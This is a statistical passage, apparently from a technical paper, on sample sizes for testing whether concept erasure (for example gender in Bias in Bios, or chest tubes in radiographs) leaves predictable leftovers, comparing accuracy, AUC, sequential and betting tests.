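The difference can matter even when the AUC is exactly 0.5. Suppose all the negatives score close to zero, while half of the positives score well above zero and the other half well below. Every positive outranks either all the negatives or none of them, so S₁² is 1/4, and S₀² is close to zero because about half of the positives outrank each negative. With equal classes, the variance is 1/(2N) instead of 1/(3N). The 95% upper bound is then 1.16/√N above the measured AUC, instead of the 0.95/√N given by the chance formula. A score's distance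 from zero predicts the concept perfectly here, so an AUC of 0.5 does not prove that the scores carry no information.

### Converting between accuracy and AUC

Detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes 15,500 examples in accuracy and 20,600 in AUC. AUC is not necessarily the worse choice, because the two advantages are on different scales and the same probe normally has a larger one in AUC.

Suppose the negatives' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the positives' scores follow the same distribution shifted up by d. The best threshold is halfway between the means, and it gives an accuracy of Φ(d/2), where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier for majority votes. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's score has mean d and standard deviation √2, so the AUC is Φ(d/√2). Near chance, Φ is almost a straight line,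 and

δ ≈ √2 × ε.

A probe that is right 51% of the time therefore has an AUC of about 0.514. Putting δ = √2ε into 2.06/δ² gives 1.03/ε² examples, two thirds of the 1.55/ε² that accuracy needs. The last column of the table below uses a third statistic, the difference between the average scores of positives and negatives, which a t-test compares with zero.

| True accuracy | AUC of the same probe | Examples using accuracy | Examples using AUC | Examples using mean scores |
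|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.571 | 620 | 410 | 390 |
| 52% | 0.528 | 3,900 | 2,600 | 2,500 |
| 51% | 0.514 | 15,500 | 10,300 | 9,800 |

These ratios are old results in statistics. *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Two-Sample Tests* (Mood, 1954) compared other tests with the t-test for detecting a shift between two normal distributions. The rank test, which is equivalent to testing the AUC, had an efficiency of 3/π, or about 95%. The median test, which is related to the sign test, had an efficiency of 2/π, or about 64%, meaning that the t-test needs 64 examples where the median test needs 100. The median test counts how many members of each group lie above the pooled median, and accuracy is based on the same counts when the probe's threshold is at that median. Dividing 2/π by 3/π gives the two thirds in the table.

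Accuracy loses efficiency because it treats a score just above the threshold like one far above it. Rounding a probe's scores to yes or no before calculating AUC gives exactly the balanced accuracy. The rounding turns every comparison between two scores on the same side of the threshold into a tie, which discards the information about which was higher.

The factor of √2 depends on the normal shape. In general, the AUC advantage δ is less than 2ε, where ε is the advantage in balanced accuracy at the best threshold. The AUC is the area under a curve that plots, for every threshold, the share of positives above it against the share of negatives above it. If the best balanced accuracy is 0.5 + ε, the curve never rises more than 2ε above the diagonal, so the area under it exceeds 0.5 by less than 2ε. If higher scores always go with a higher probability of the concept, the curve is also concave.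 It then lies on or above the two straight lines that join the best threshold's point to the corners. The area under those lines is 0.5 + ε, so δ lies between ε and 2ε.

AUC needs fewer examples than accuracy (2.06/δ² against 1.55/ε²) only if δ exceeds ε by more than about 15%. Normally distributed scores easily meet this condition. For scores with a sharp central peak and long tails, as in the Laplace distribution, δ and ε are almost equal when shifts are small, so AUC needs a third more examples than accuracy. With evenly spread scores, δ is about 2ε and AUC needs only a third as many.

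AUC is also a safe alternative to comparing mean scores. Hodges and Lehmann (1956, *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test*) proved that when two continuous distributions have the same shape and differ only by a shift, the rank test's efficiency relative to the t-test never falls below 0.864. In large samples, the AUC test therefore needs at most about 16% more examples than the t-test, and for Laplace-distributed scores it needs a third fewer.

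If the tolerance is in accuracy points, a researcher can bound the AUC advantage by the same number, which also bounds the accuracy advantage as long as the ROC curve is concave. For a tolerance of one point, this takes 20,600 examples. Using the table's 10,300 instead requires assuming that the scores are normally distributed. The concavity assumption can also fail, as in the earlier example of a coordinate with equal group means. There, the rule "positive means woman" is right 90% of the time, but a random woman outranks a random man only 81% of the time. A researcher who sized the test by AUC alone would underestimate how accurately an observer could tell women from men using that coordinate.

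### Simulations of accuracy as a test statistic

Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021), in *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection*, measured how much power researchers lose by testing accuracy. Brain imaging and genetics motivated the study, because researchers in those fields often test whether two groups differ by training a classifier and checking whether it beats chance. The study compared this method with two-group tests, which compare the distributions directly, without a trained probe.

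In the basic simulation, each dataset had 40 examples with 23 normally distributed coordinates. One class was shifted by the same amount in every coordinate, and the shift was zero, intermediate or large. An ideal classifier would be right about 71% of the time at the intermediate shift and 87% at the large one, so both shifts were far larger than the difference left by a nearly successful erasure. The researchers generated 1,000 datasets per setting and applied seven accuracy tests and nine two-group tests to each. The accuracy tests used linear classifiers, scored either on their own training data or by fourfold cross-validation, which trains on three quarters of the data, tests on the remaining quarter, and repeats this until each quarter has been tested. To obtain a p-value, the researchers shuffled the class labels 300 times and recomputed the statistic each time.

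The two-group tests had more power than the classification tests, most visibly at the intermediate shift. Hotelling's test, which compares the two mean vectors, had roughly twice the power there of its closest classification counterpart, Fisher's linear discriminant scored on its training data. The two-group tests also had more power with 400 examples and 230 coordinates and, less clearly, with heavy-tailed data. The one exception was when the coordinates were correlated and the groups differed in a direction in which the data varied little; neither family then had a clear advantage.

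Rosenblatt and colleagues found a similar gap in real data. About 200 people had each listened to 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds in a brain scanner. A two-group test found 1,232 small regions whose activity differed between the two kinds of sound. An accuracy test with the same error control found 441, and 399 of those were among the 1,232.

They suggest several reasons for the loss. Holding out data for testing leaves less for learning the difference. Tuning a classifier for the best predictions also gave it too little regularisation (a penalty that keeps the learned weights small) for detecting a difference. Finally, accuracy can only change in steps, which are 2.5 percentage points with 40 examples, so the test's false-alarm rate often has to be set below the allowed 5%. Breaking ties at random is the standard fix for this, but when Rosenblatt and colleagues tried it in a 2017 version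 of the paper, the accuracy tests still performed worse.

They recommend larger test sets, stronger regularisation and the leave-one-out bootstrap for researchers who want to evaluate a particular classifier and so cannot switch to a two-group test. The leave-one-out bootstrap trains many classifiers on samples drawn with replacement, scores each example with every classifier that did not train on it, and averages the results, which smooths out the steps in the accuracy estimate. In the simulations, the bootstrap raised the power of the accuracy tests, though not to the level of the two-group tests. The binomial formulas do not apply to this average because the same examples are used for both training and testing, so its p-value has to come from shuffled labels.

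Most erasure checks have thousands of test examples, and with 15,500 of them accuracy changes in steps of less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Using accuracy still loses power in large samples. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two-sample testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2016) analyses two normal distributions as the number of dimensions grows with the sample and the means move so close together that even the best classifier approaches chance. With half of the data for training and half for testing, the accuracy of Fisher's discriminant has an efficiency of at most 1/√π, or 0.564, relative to Hotelling's test, so it needs at least 1.77 times as many examples for the same power. This factor counts both training and test examples, whereas the factor of about 1.57 between the accuracy and mean-score columns of the table applies to a probe that is already trained.

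A test can avoid this loss by using the classifier's predicted probabilities. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (Kim, Lee and Lei, 2018) proposes one that averages the squared distance between each prediction and the overall share of positives, then compares that average with its values under shuffled labels. The paper proves that with Fisher's discriminant, this test matches the power of Hotelling's test for small differences between normal distributions, where Hotelling's is optimal. The test also trains on all the data, so rounding to yes or no explains only part of the difference in power between it and a test of held-out accuracy.

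The choice of test depends on the kind of leftover the researcher expects. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues recommend a specialised test when the difference can be specified in advance, and a flexible classifier when the data are plentiful and structured but the difference is hard to describe. Linear leftovers are differences between the class means, so they suit a specialised test. Nonlinear leftovers are usually hard to describe in advance, which makes a trained probe difficult to replace, but the researcher can score it with a statistic other than accuracy.

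### A leftover concentrated in a few examples

Suppose an eraser fails completely on 2% of biographies, perhaps because they contain an unusual phrase, and works perfectly on the other 98%. A probe that recognises the failures classifies all of them correctly, along with half of the rest, so its accuracy is 0.02 + 0.49 = 51%. Detecting this through accuracy takes the usual 15,500 examples. With 500 examples, the accuracy test would detect the leftover predictability only about 12% of the time.

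But suppose the probe gives the exposed biographies a probability near 0 or 1 and all others a probability near 0.5, and the researcher decides beforehand to test predictions above 90% or below 10% separately. A test set of 500 will contain about ten such predictions, all correct. If the probe had no information, each would be a coin flip, and even five correct out of five would have a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. Since 97% of test sets of 500 contain at least five confident predictions, the test will almost certainly detect the leftover predictability. About 340 examples are enough for 80% power.

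The AUC falls between these two methods. A positive outranks a negative whenever at least one of them is exposed, and half the time otherwise, so the AUC is 0.5198. If the remaining scores vary at random, detecting that the AUC is above 0.5 takes about 5,300 examples. If they are all equal, a few hundred are enough, because ties add no noise.

This saving requires a probe that is confident only about the exposed biographies. If it were also confident about a random tenth of the unexposed ones, its confident predictions would be right only 58% of the time, and the required number of examples would rise to about 1,800. The confidence cutoff must also be set before looking at the test results, because trying many cutoffs makes it more likely that some subset will look striking by chance.

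Ruling out a leftover of this kind also takes few examples. If a probe made confident predictions on 2% or more of all biographies, a sample of 149 would contain none of those biographies at most 4.9% of the time. So if the probe makes no confident predictions on 149 examples, the 95% upper bound on their share is 2%. This result does not exclude a weak leftover that raises the accuracy on every biography to 51%, which still takes thousands of examples to detect.

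The two kinds of leftover can do different harm even when overall accuracy is the same. With the weak one, an observer learns almost nothing about anyone from a single text, but with the concentrated one, the observer learns the gender of one person in fifty with certainty. A tolerance for average accuracy does not distinguish between them, so it makes sense to set a separate tolerance for the most confident predictions.

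### Stopping early

All the numbers so far apply when the researcher chooses the size of the test set in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald's classical sequential test may instead stop after any answer. It compares two possible true accuracies, such as 50% and 51%, by keeping a running ratio of their likelihoods. In this example, the ratio is multiplied by 0.51/0.50 for every right answer and by 0.49/0.50 for every wrong one. If the ratio gets high enough, the researcher concludes that some predictability is left over, and if it gets low enough, the researcher rules out a leftover of a full percentage point.

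Suppose the researcher accepts a 5% risk of ruling out a real one-point leftover and a 20% risk of failing a perfect erasure. The test then stops when the ratio rises to 4.75 or falls to 1/16. The ratio's logarithm changes by about 2ε² per answer on average, and dividing the average distance to the stopping points by this rate gives the expected number of examples. The test needs about 9,500 on average if the erasure is perfect and 6,700 if the leftover is exactly one point, compared with 15,500 for the fixed test. If the eraser has failed badly and the true accuracy is 55%, the average is below 900. The average is highest, at about 10,800, when the leftover is half a point, and individual runs can go well past 15,500.

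Testing by betting, unlike Wald's test, doesn't require a specific alternative. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before seeing each label, stakes a fraction λ of their current wealth on the probe's prediction. The wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ if the prediction is right and by 1 − λ if it is wrong. If the probe has no information, the game is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. The researcher can therefore check the wealth after every bet and report leftover predictability once the wealth reaches 20, while keeping the false-alarm risk to at most 5%.

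*Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2021) turned this idea into a general method for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. It relates the expected number of examples to the gambler's regret, which measures how far the betting strategy falls short of the best one in hindsight. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2023) uses a classifier to set the bets. The method bets on each new example and then adds it to the training data. A leftover found this way is evidence about the representation rather than about one finished probe.

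The number of examples the test needs depends on the size of the stakes. For an accuracy of 51%, the best fixed stake is λ = 0.02. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by about 0.0002 per example and reaches ln 20 after about 15,000 examples on average. If the true accuracy is only 50.5%, the same stake produces no growth, and the test may never stop. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore adjust the stake after every bet based on past results, up to half the wealth. They proved that their test eventually detects any difference as long as the classifier does better than chance on average.

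Podkopaev and Ramdas also analysed bets scaled by the classifier's confidence. With yes-or-no bets and the best available classifier, log-wealth grows at a rate proportional to ε². With confidence-weighted bets, the rate is between a quarter and a half of the expected margin, which is the average confidence, counted as negative when the prediction is wrong. For the eraser that fails on 2% of biographies, the margin is 0.02, while ε² is only 0.0001. A gambler who stakes half of the wealth on each confident prediction and nothing on the others reaches a wealth of 20 after eight correct predictions, or about 400 biographies. If the leftover is spread evenly and the scores are normal, the margin is only about 0.0006, and confidence-weighting speeds up the growth by a factor of at most about 1.6. Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that overconfident classifiers reduce the test's power, so it is better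 to train for accurate probabilities than for the largest margin.

Their experiments mainly compared the classifier-based test with sequential tests based on kernels, which are functions that measure the similarity of two examples. On 802 photographs of faces, split by emotion, both kinds of test always detected the difference eventually, but the classifier-based test needed fewer images. On pairs of handwritten digits, the kernel-based test needed twice as much data to reach full power. However, the kernel-based test was faster on a synthetic problem whose dependence had no local structure.

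The betting test described here can detect a leftover but cannot rule one out, so after a perfect erasure it will usually run until the data are used up. To rule out a one-point advantage, the gambler has to bet against an accuracy of 51%, at odds that would be fair if 51% were the true accuracy. When the erasure is perfect, this takes about 15,000 examples on average, roughly as many as the fixed test with 80% power. Early stopping also distorts the estimated size of the leftover, because a test is more likely to stop when luck has pushed the score up.

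Sequential testing is most useful when someone has to label each example by hand, or when a system produces records continuously. The 99,335 test biographies in *Bias in Bios* already have gender labels, and a trained probe can score them quickly, so stopping after 10,000 would save little time and give a less precise bound.

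## How much more does a rare concept cost?

The test set for a rare concept must be 1/(4π(1 − π)) times as large as for a concept present in half the examples, where π is the prevalence, the share of examples that have the concept. For both balanced accuracy and AUC, this factor is about 2.8 at a prevalence of 10%, 5.3 at 5% and 25 at 1%. Plain accuracy can fail to detect leftover predictability, because it may stay at its baseline however many examples the researcher collects.

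### Why plain accuracy fails

Suppose that 5% of examples have the concept and that the probe's scores for positives and negatives follow normal distributions of equal width, with the positives' mean 0.2 standard deviations higher. The AUC is then about 0.556, and a threshold halfway between the means gives a balanced accuracy of 54%. A test set of a few thousand examples would be large enough to detect this leftover predictability.

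Yet no useful threshold has higher plain accuracy than always answering "absent". Answering "present" improves plain accuracy only for scores at which positives outnumber negatives. Negatives are 19 times as common, so such a score must be more than 19 times as likely for a positive as for a negative. For a score x standard deviations above the negatives' mean, this likelihood ratio is exp(0.2x − 0.02), which reaches 19 at x = 14.8. Scores that high practically never occur. Always answering "absent" is right 95% of the time, while the halfway threshold, which uses the leftover information, is right only 54% of the time.

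Plain accuracy can therefore reveal a few confident identifications, but not a weak signal spread across all examples. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) uses the same prevalence to argue for balanced accuracy.

The problem also arises with milder imbalance. Simai and colleagues list a majority-class baseline of 63.1% for the concept in DIAL-Sentiment, another of their text datasets. After erasure, three additional kinds of probe all scored within one point of that baseline. But if the scores are normally distributed, a probe with an AUC of 0.61 and a balanced accuracy of 58% would also be within one point, with a plain accuracy of 63.9% at best. For gender in the biographies, where the baseline is 53.7%, a probe with a balanced accuracy of 54% would exceed the baseline by only about 1.3 points in plain accuracy.

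Plain accuracy can also change a lot when the information in the scores hardly changes. In *RadSight* (2026), a study of AI models that interpret radiology images, balancing the training data lowered the accuracy of anomaly detection from 83.75% to 71.65%, while the average AUC fell only from 79.69% to 79.04%. Much of the accuracy of the model trained on unbalanced data came from favouring the common answer.

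### The cost in balanced accuracy and AUC

The advantage in balanced accuracy is half the difference between the hit rate (the share of positives that the probe calls "present") and the false-alarm rate (the share of negatives that it calls "present"). *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) uses this identity in a proof. Each rate is calculated within a single class, so prevalence doesn't change the true advantage. It does affect the precision of the estimate, because only the positives can be used to estimate the hit rate.

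With m positives, n negatives, a hit rate of h and a false-alarm rate of f, the variance of the measured balanced accuracy is

h(1 − h)/(4m) + f(1 − f)/(4n).

Zhou and Yu (2026), in *From Imbalance to Evidence*, standardise a classifier's average error with the same expression. For a probe near chance that answers "present" about half the time, h and f are both close to 1/2, and the variance becomes (1/m + 1/n)/16. If N is the total number of examples, m is πN and n is (1 − π)N, so this equals 1/(16π(1 − π)N). The requirements of a 5% false-alarm risk and 80% power then give

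N = (z_α + z_β)²/(16π(1 − π)ε²) = 0.386/(π(1 − π)ε²).

A probe that rarely predicts "present" has a smaller variance, so the formula overestimates N for it. A constant probe has zero variance, and Zhou and Yu assign it a p-value of 1, meaning no evidence of a difference.

For AUC, the variance at chance from the previous section becomes 1/(12π(1 − π)N) in large samples, and the same steps give

N = 0.515/(π(1 − π)δ²).

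| Prevalence | Factor over a balanced set | Examples for ε = 0.02 | Positives among them | Examples for δ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3,900 | 1,930 | 5,200 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 6,000 | 1,210 | 8,100 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 10,700 | 1,070 | 14,300 |
| 5% | 5.3 | 20,300 | 1,020 | 27,100 |
| 1% | 25 | 97,600 | 980 | 130,000 |
| 0.1% | 250 | 967,000 | 970 | 1.29 million |

Rarity multiplies both requirements by the same factor, so it does not change which statistic is more efficient.

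Medical statisticians have derived the same dependence on prevalence for models that predict a patient's risk of an illness. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the variance of the AUC that assumes normal scores within each class and has π(1 − π)N in the denominator. At an AUC of 0.5, the formula reduces to the expression above. In simulations with as few as 50 positives, its standard errors were within about 4% of the true ones when the scores were close to normal.

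Detecting a small difference in AUC takes more data near chance than in the typical medical study. According to Pavlou and colleagues, showing that a model's AUC exceeds a target of 0.72 by 0.03 takes over 4,500 patients at a prevalence of 10%. At the same prevalence, detecting an AUC of 0.53 instead of 0.50 takes about 6,400 examples, because the variance of the estimated AUC is larger near chance.

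### How much do extra negatives help?

A test set with m positives and n negatives is as informative as a balanced set of 4mn/(m + n) examples, which stays below 4m however many negatives the researcher adds. Detecting or ruling out a two-point advantage in balanced accuracy therefore takes about 970 positives, even with unlimited negatives. In the table, the number of positives levels off near that number as the concept gets rarer, while the total number of examples grows without limit.

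With m positives and n negatives, the minimum detectable advantage in balanced accuracy is 0.62 × √(1/m + 1/n). For 100 positives, this minimum is 8.8 percentage points with 100 negatives and 6.2 with unlimited negatives, so adding negatives can reduce it by at most 29.3%. Katki, Berndt and colleagues (2023), in *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case*, find the same limit in genetic studies that compare people with a disease to people without it. Compared with one negative per positive, four shrink the minimum detectable effect by 20.9%, ten by 25.8% and fifty by 28.6%.

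Epidemiologists therefore often stop at four negatives per positive. Katki and colleagues show that this rule of thumb assumes the usual 5% significance level. At the much stricter level used in genome-wide studies, which test millions of genetic variants, a study with 20% power at one negative per positive has 65% power at four and 84% at fifty. Adding negatives shrinks the minimum detectable effect by the same percentages as before, but at a strict threshold a small reduction can raise power a great deal.

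*External validation of clinical prediction models* explains that researchers in medical prediction often treat the number of positives as the effective sample size. Common advice is to have at least 100 positives and 100 negatives, and preferably more than 250 of each. Pavlou and colleagues trace one version of the 100 minimum to a calculation for detecting an AUC difference of 0.1. For a probe near chance, the smallest detectable advantage with 100 examples per class is also almost exactly 0.1. With 250 per class, it is still 0.064, which is too large for most erasure checks.

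Balanced accuracy also changes in large steps when there are very few positives. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) derives its exact distribution for a classifier that guesses at random but gives a fixed number of "present" answers. With m positives and n negatives, each additional hit then raises balanced accuracy by (m + n)/(2mn). With 20 positives and thousands of negatives, that is about 2.5 percentage points, so a single lucky guess can make the leftover predictability appear to exceed the tolerance.

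The same limit applies to comparisons between groups. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) simulated a test for whether a model's ROC curve differs between two groups of people. With balanced data and 1,000 test examples, the test reached 80% power only for AUC differences of 0.1 or more. When the groups or the outcomes were unbalanced, power remained low even with 2,000 examples.

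### Deliberately balanced samples

A researcher can test on equal numbers of positives and negatives instead of a random sample. At 1% prevalence and a two-point advantage, this reduces the test set from about 98,000 examples to 3,900. Balancing the classes doesn't change what balanced accuracy and AUC measure, because both depend only on how the probe scores the examples in each class.

The balanced set needs 1,930 positives, though, about twice as many as the random sample contains. If nobody knows which records have the concept, finding that many requires labelling about 193,000 records. Balanced sampling saves work when the labels already exist and running the model takes most of the effort, or when a register lists the positives.

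Discarding available negatives makes the test less sensitive. With 98,000 labelled examples, of which 980 are positive, the minimum detectable advantage is two points. If the researcher keeps only 980 of the negatives, it rises to 2.8 points. When both classes cost money, the most informative test set for a given budget has √(c₁/c₀) negatives per positive, where c₁ and c₀ are the costs of one positive and one negative. If a positive costs 25 times as much as a negative, the best ratio is five negatives per positive.

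Precision, the share of a probe's "present" answers that are correct, depends on prevalence, so a balanced sample does not measure it directly. With a hit rate of 52% and a false-alarm rate of 48%, an advantage of two points, 52% of the "present" answers are correct on a balanced sample. In a population with a prevalence of 1%, only 1.08% are correct, so a "present" answer hardly changes what an observer should believe about a person. Plain accuracy also depends on prevalence, and a probe trained on balanced data predicts probabilities that are too high for the population. *ImDrug* (2022), a benchmark for drug discovery, defines a "balanced precision" that adjusts for differences in class size. This is useful for comparing datasets but cannot replace precision at the true prevalence.

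A researcher who knows what fraction of the negatives entered the sample can recover the true precision by reweighting. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, tried this on 1,295 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. They kept all 289 patients who had a clot and drew 289 of the 1,006 who did not. A blood test was abnormal in 271 of the patients with a clot and, on average, in 178 of the sampled patients without one. Without reweighting, these counts give a precision of 60%. Each sampled patient without a clot represents 1,006/289, or 3.48, such patients, and applying that weight gives a precision of 30%, the same as in the full group.

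The sample must also represent each class fairly. Biesheuvel and colleagues warn against collecting cases and controls from routine records, because doctors decide whom to test partly based on earlier results. Katki and colleagues note that small biases from borrowed controls can cancel the gain in power. In an erasure check, if the positives come from one website and the negatives from another, a probe can score well by detecting the website. If a keyword search finds the positives, the test covers only people whose texts contain the keyword.

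Balancing the probe's training data is a separate decision. A classifier trained on very unbalanced data can reach a low average loss by favouring the larger class, which makes it less sensitive to real differences. Zhou and Yu found in simulations that the usual test becomes too conservative under severe imbalance. They divide the larger class into blocks about the size of the smaller one, train a classifier on each block plus the smaller class, and score all the classifiers on the same held-out sample. They then combine the p-values with a rule that accounts for the shared data. In their simulations, this typically had more power than competing methods. He et al. more simply weight the two classes equally in the training loss, without changing the test set.

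### Chest tubes without a collapsed lung

He and colleagues also tested erasure on 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. The legitimate use of the data was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that is commonly treated with a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886.

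To measure what the representation reveals beyond the diagnosis, the researchers tested the probe separately among images with and without a pneumothorax. They divided the data into five test folds, so that each image served as test data once. The two groups in each fold differ greatly in how much they can show:

| Images in one test fold | With a tube | Without a tube | Standard error of the AUC at chance |
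|---|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | 34 | 3,174 | 0.050 |
| Pneumothorax | 250 to 252 | 389 | 0.023 |

The variance formula gives the first standard error as √(3,209/(12 × 34 × 3,174)) = 0.0498. Although the group has 3,208 images, a balanced set of about 135 would give the same standard error. If a probe has an AUC of 0.5 on this group, the 95% upper bound is 0.58, and the minimum detectable advantage is 0.12. Averaging over the five folds reduces the standard error to about 0.022, assuming all the images are independent.

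A near-chance score in this group is therefore weak evidence of erasure. The researchers also fitted their own eraser, TC-LEACE, which equalises the class means separately for each diagnosis, on the images to be released. A logistic-regression probe then had an AUC of 0.502 among the images without a pneumothorax, but the upper bound is about 0.54 even over all five folds. Ruling out an AUC advantage of 0.02 would take about 1,300 images with a tube and no pneumothorax, and the whole dataset has 170. At the hospital's rate, finding 1,300 would take about 123,000 radiographs without a pneumothorax.

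The main result combines the two groups into a conditional AUC, weighting each group by its number of positive–negative pairs. The group without a pneumothorax has 34 × 3,174 pairs and gets 52.5% of the weight, although its AUC is by far the less precise. The combined standard error at chance is 0.028 per fold. Weighting each group by its precision would reduce this to 0.021, as much as 80% more data would, but the result would measure something slightly different because the other group would dominate the average.

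Even so, the data were enough to detect a large leftover. After LEACE, the conditional AUC was 0.771, with a 95% interval from 0.744 to 0.797. To separate such a score from noise, He and colleagues set a margin before examining the results. They repeatedly shuffled the tube labels among training images with the same diagnosis, trained the probe on the shuffled labels and computed its conditional AUC. The margin is the distance from 0.5 to the 97.5th percentile of these AUCs, but at least 0.02. It was 0.0785 for the radiographs, so 0.771 is far above the required 0.5785. For the celebrity photographs in CelebA, the margin was 0.0233.

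The shortage of positives explains part of this difference. The CelebA margin came from more than 40,000 photographs, and each attribute was present in at least 5% of them. But random variation in the radiograph test images would by itself put the 97.5th percentile only about 0.056 above chance for a single fold, and 0.025 for the average of five. Much of the remaining difference may come from the probes. A network trained on shuffled labels still computes some function of the image, and if images with tubes resemble one another, that function may rank most of them high or most of them low.

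The number of shuffles also affects how stable the margin is. The radiograph margin comes from 20 shuffles with one image model, so its 97.5th percentile lies between the two highest AUCs, and one unusual shuffle can move it considerably. The CelebA margin uses 400 AUCs, from ten shuffles for each combination of ten attribute pairs and four models.

The same margin was used to compare the two erasers: TC-LEACE passed if its conditional AUC was less than 0.0785 above LEACE's. He and colleagues call it "a detection margin, not a tolerance for additional leakage". This matters because a margin based on noise grows as the data shrink, so a smaller study would accept a larger increase. With two secondary image models, TC-LEACE raised the conditional AUC by 0.025 and 0.023. These increases were detectable, since both 95% intervals exclude zero, but they were well within the margin. They would have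 exceeded the CelebA margin or come very close to it. For the main model, the interval for the difference runs from −0.021 to 0.014, and its upper limit bounds the possible increase much more tightly than the 0.0785 margin does.

Rare combinations also made it harder to choose a probe before the final test. The researchers planned to choose between logistic regression and a neural network by conditional AUC on validation data. Those data contained only one to nine images per fold with a tube but no pneumothorax, so they had to use the ordinary AUC. With the secondary models, this sometimes selected the weaker probe. The chosen probes had conditional AUCs of 0.671 and 0.648 after LEACE, while the neural network alone reached 0.723 and 0.731.

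Positive examples are also scarce in other work on chest radiographs. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports probe results by subgroup, including patients with and without chest drains. Where a subgroup has too few positives for the bootstrap, the paper gives an AUC without a confidence interval.

### Concepts with many classes

For a concept with K possible values, such as occupation, balanced accuracy is the mean of the K hit rates, one for each class. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) emphasises that every class has the same weight, whatever its size. Its baseline is 1/K regardless of the class sizes, as *Affective Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2020) points out. If a probe guesses evenly among the classes, and class k has n_k test examples, the variance is

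(K − 1)/K⁴ × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_K).

The smallest class can account for most of this sum. With ten classes of 1,000 examples each, the standard error is 0.3 points. If one of those classes has only 20 examples, the standard error rises to 0.73 points. That class then accounts for 85% of the variance, so adding examples to the other nine would barely reduce the error.

An average over classes can also hide leftover predictability in one of them. With ten classes, if the probe recognises one class 20 percentage points more often than chance and the others at the chance rate, balanced accuracy rises by only two points. Testing each class against all the others avoids this, and Avitan and colleagues suggest the same approach for erasing a class. Each test treats its class as a rare binary concept, so the formulas above apply. With ten equally common classes, every test has a prevalence of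 10% and needs 2.8 times as many examples as a balanced one. For the 28 occupations in *Bias in Bios*, the factor would be 7.3 if all were equally common, and it is higher for the rarer ones.

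## How much data do the eraser and the probe need?

The eraser and the probe each estimate a direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and both estimates are poor unless the labelled examples far outnumber the dimensions. With 768 dimensions and 7,200 fitting examples, LEACE can remove a concept exactly from its fitting sample, yet the best linear probe can still predict the concept on new data with about 63% accuracy. Too little training data for the probe makes the concept look less predictable than it is. If the best linear probe would be 52% accurate, one trained on 7,200 examples is only about 50.3% accurate, and a larger test set cannot make up the difference.

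### What exact erasure leaves on new data

LEACE first whitens the representation, rescaling and rotating the coordinates until they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. For a binary concept, it then removes the one direction in which the class means differ, and finally it undoes the whitening. LEACE estimates the means and covariances for these steps from the fitting sample, so the guarantee in *LEACE* need not hold on new data.

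He and colleagues estimate the size of the leftover using whitened coordinates. Let d be the number of dimensions and μ the true difference between the two class means. Suppose the fitting sample has n examples, half of them with the concept. Each coordinate of a class's sample mean then has variance 2/n, so each coordinate of the estimated difference has variance 4/n. The estimate is μ + ξ, where the error ξ has squared length of about 4d/n.

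LEACE removes the direction of μ + ξ. Nothing of that vector survives, so whatever remains of μ must exactly cancel whatever remains of ξ, and the two remainders have the same length. If μ is much longer than ξ, the removed direction is close to that of μ, and the random error ξ loses only about one of its d dimensions. The squared distance between the class means on new data is therefore about

4(d − 1)/n ≈ 4d/n.

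The strength of the original signal does not appear in this result. If each class is normally distributed, a linear probe that uses the remaining difference perfectly has an accuracy of Φ(half the distance between the means), which is

Φ(√(d/n)).

For d = 768 and n = 7,200, √(d/n) is 0.327 and the accuracy is 62.8%. Limiting the ideal advantage to ε takes about 0.16 × d/ε² fitting examples. With 768 dimensions, that is 49,000 examples for five percentage points, 306,000 for two and 1.2 million for one. Even with an eraser fitted on all 258,370 training biographies in *Bias in Bios*, the formula gives an ideal linear accuracy of 52.2% on new biographies. At a prevalence of π, the squared distance becomes d/(nπ(1 − π)), so a rare concept increases the required fitting sample by the same factor as the required test set.

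The formula fails for weak signals, because LEACE cannot leave more than there was at the start. In many dimensions, a random error is almost perpendicular to μ. If μ has length Δ, trigonometry then gives a squared leftover distance of

Δ² × (4d/n)/(Δ² + 4d/n).

This is close to 4d/n when the original signal is strong and close to Δ² when it is weak. For example, with 7,200 fitting examples and an original linear accuracy of 63%, the ideal accuracy after erasure is still 59%, because the direction the eraser removed is half noise.

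Simulations by He and colleagues show indirectly how guardedness weakens as d/n grows. They derived a formula for how much AUC a linear task probe should lose if erasure made the class means exactly equal. With 40,000 examples in 64 dimensions (625 per dimension), the formula was off by 0.003 on average. With about 31 examples per dimension, it overestimated the loss by 0.017 to 0.029, because the means were only roughly equal on new data. Adding the measured difference between the means to the formula reduced the error to between 0.001 and 0.003.

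### How much of a leftover the probe can learn

A probe also has to estimate μ from a finite sample. The 2016 version of the paper by Kim and colleagues uses a formula from a review of Soviet research on discriminant analysis. It gives the expected accuracy of Fisher's linear discriminant for two normal distributions with the same known covariance. If Δ is the distance between the class means in whitened coordinates and the probe has n training examples, half from each class, the formula is

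Φ(½ × Δ²/√(Δ² + 4d/n)).

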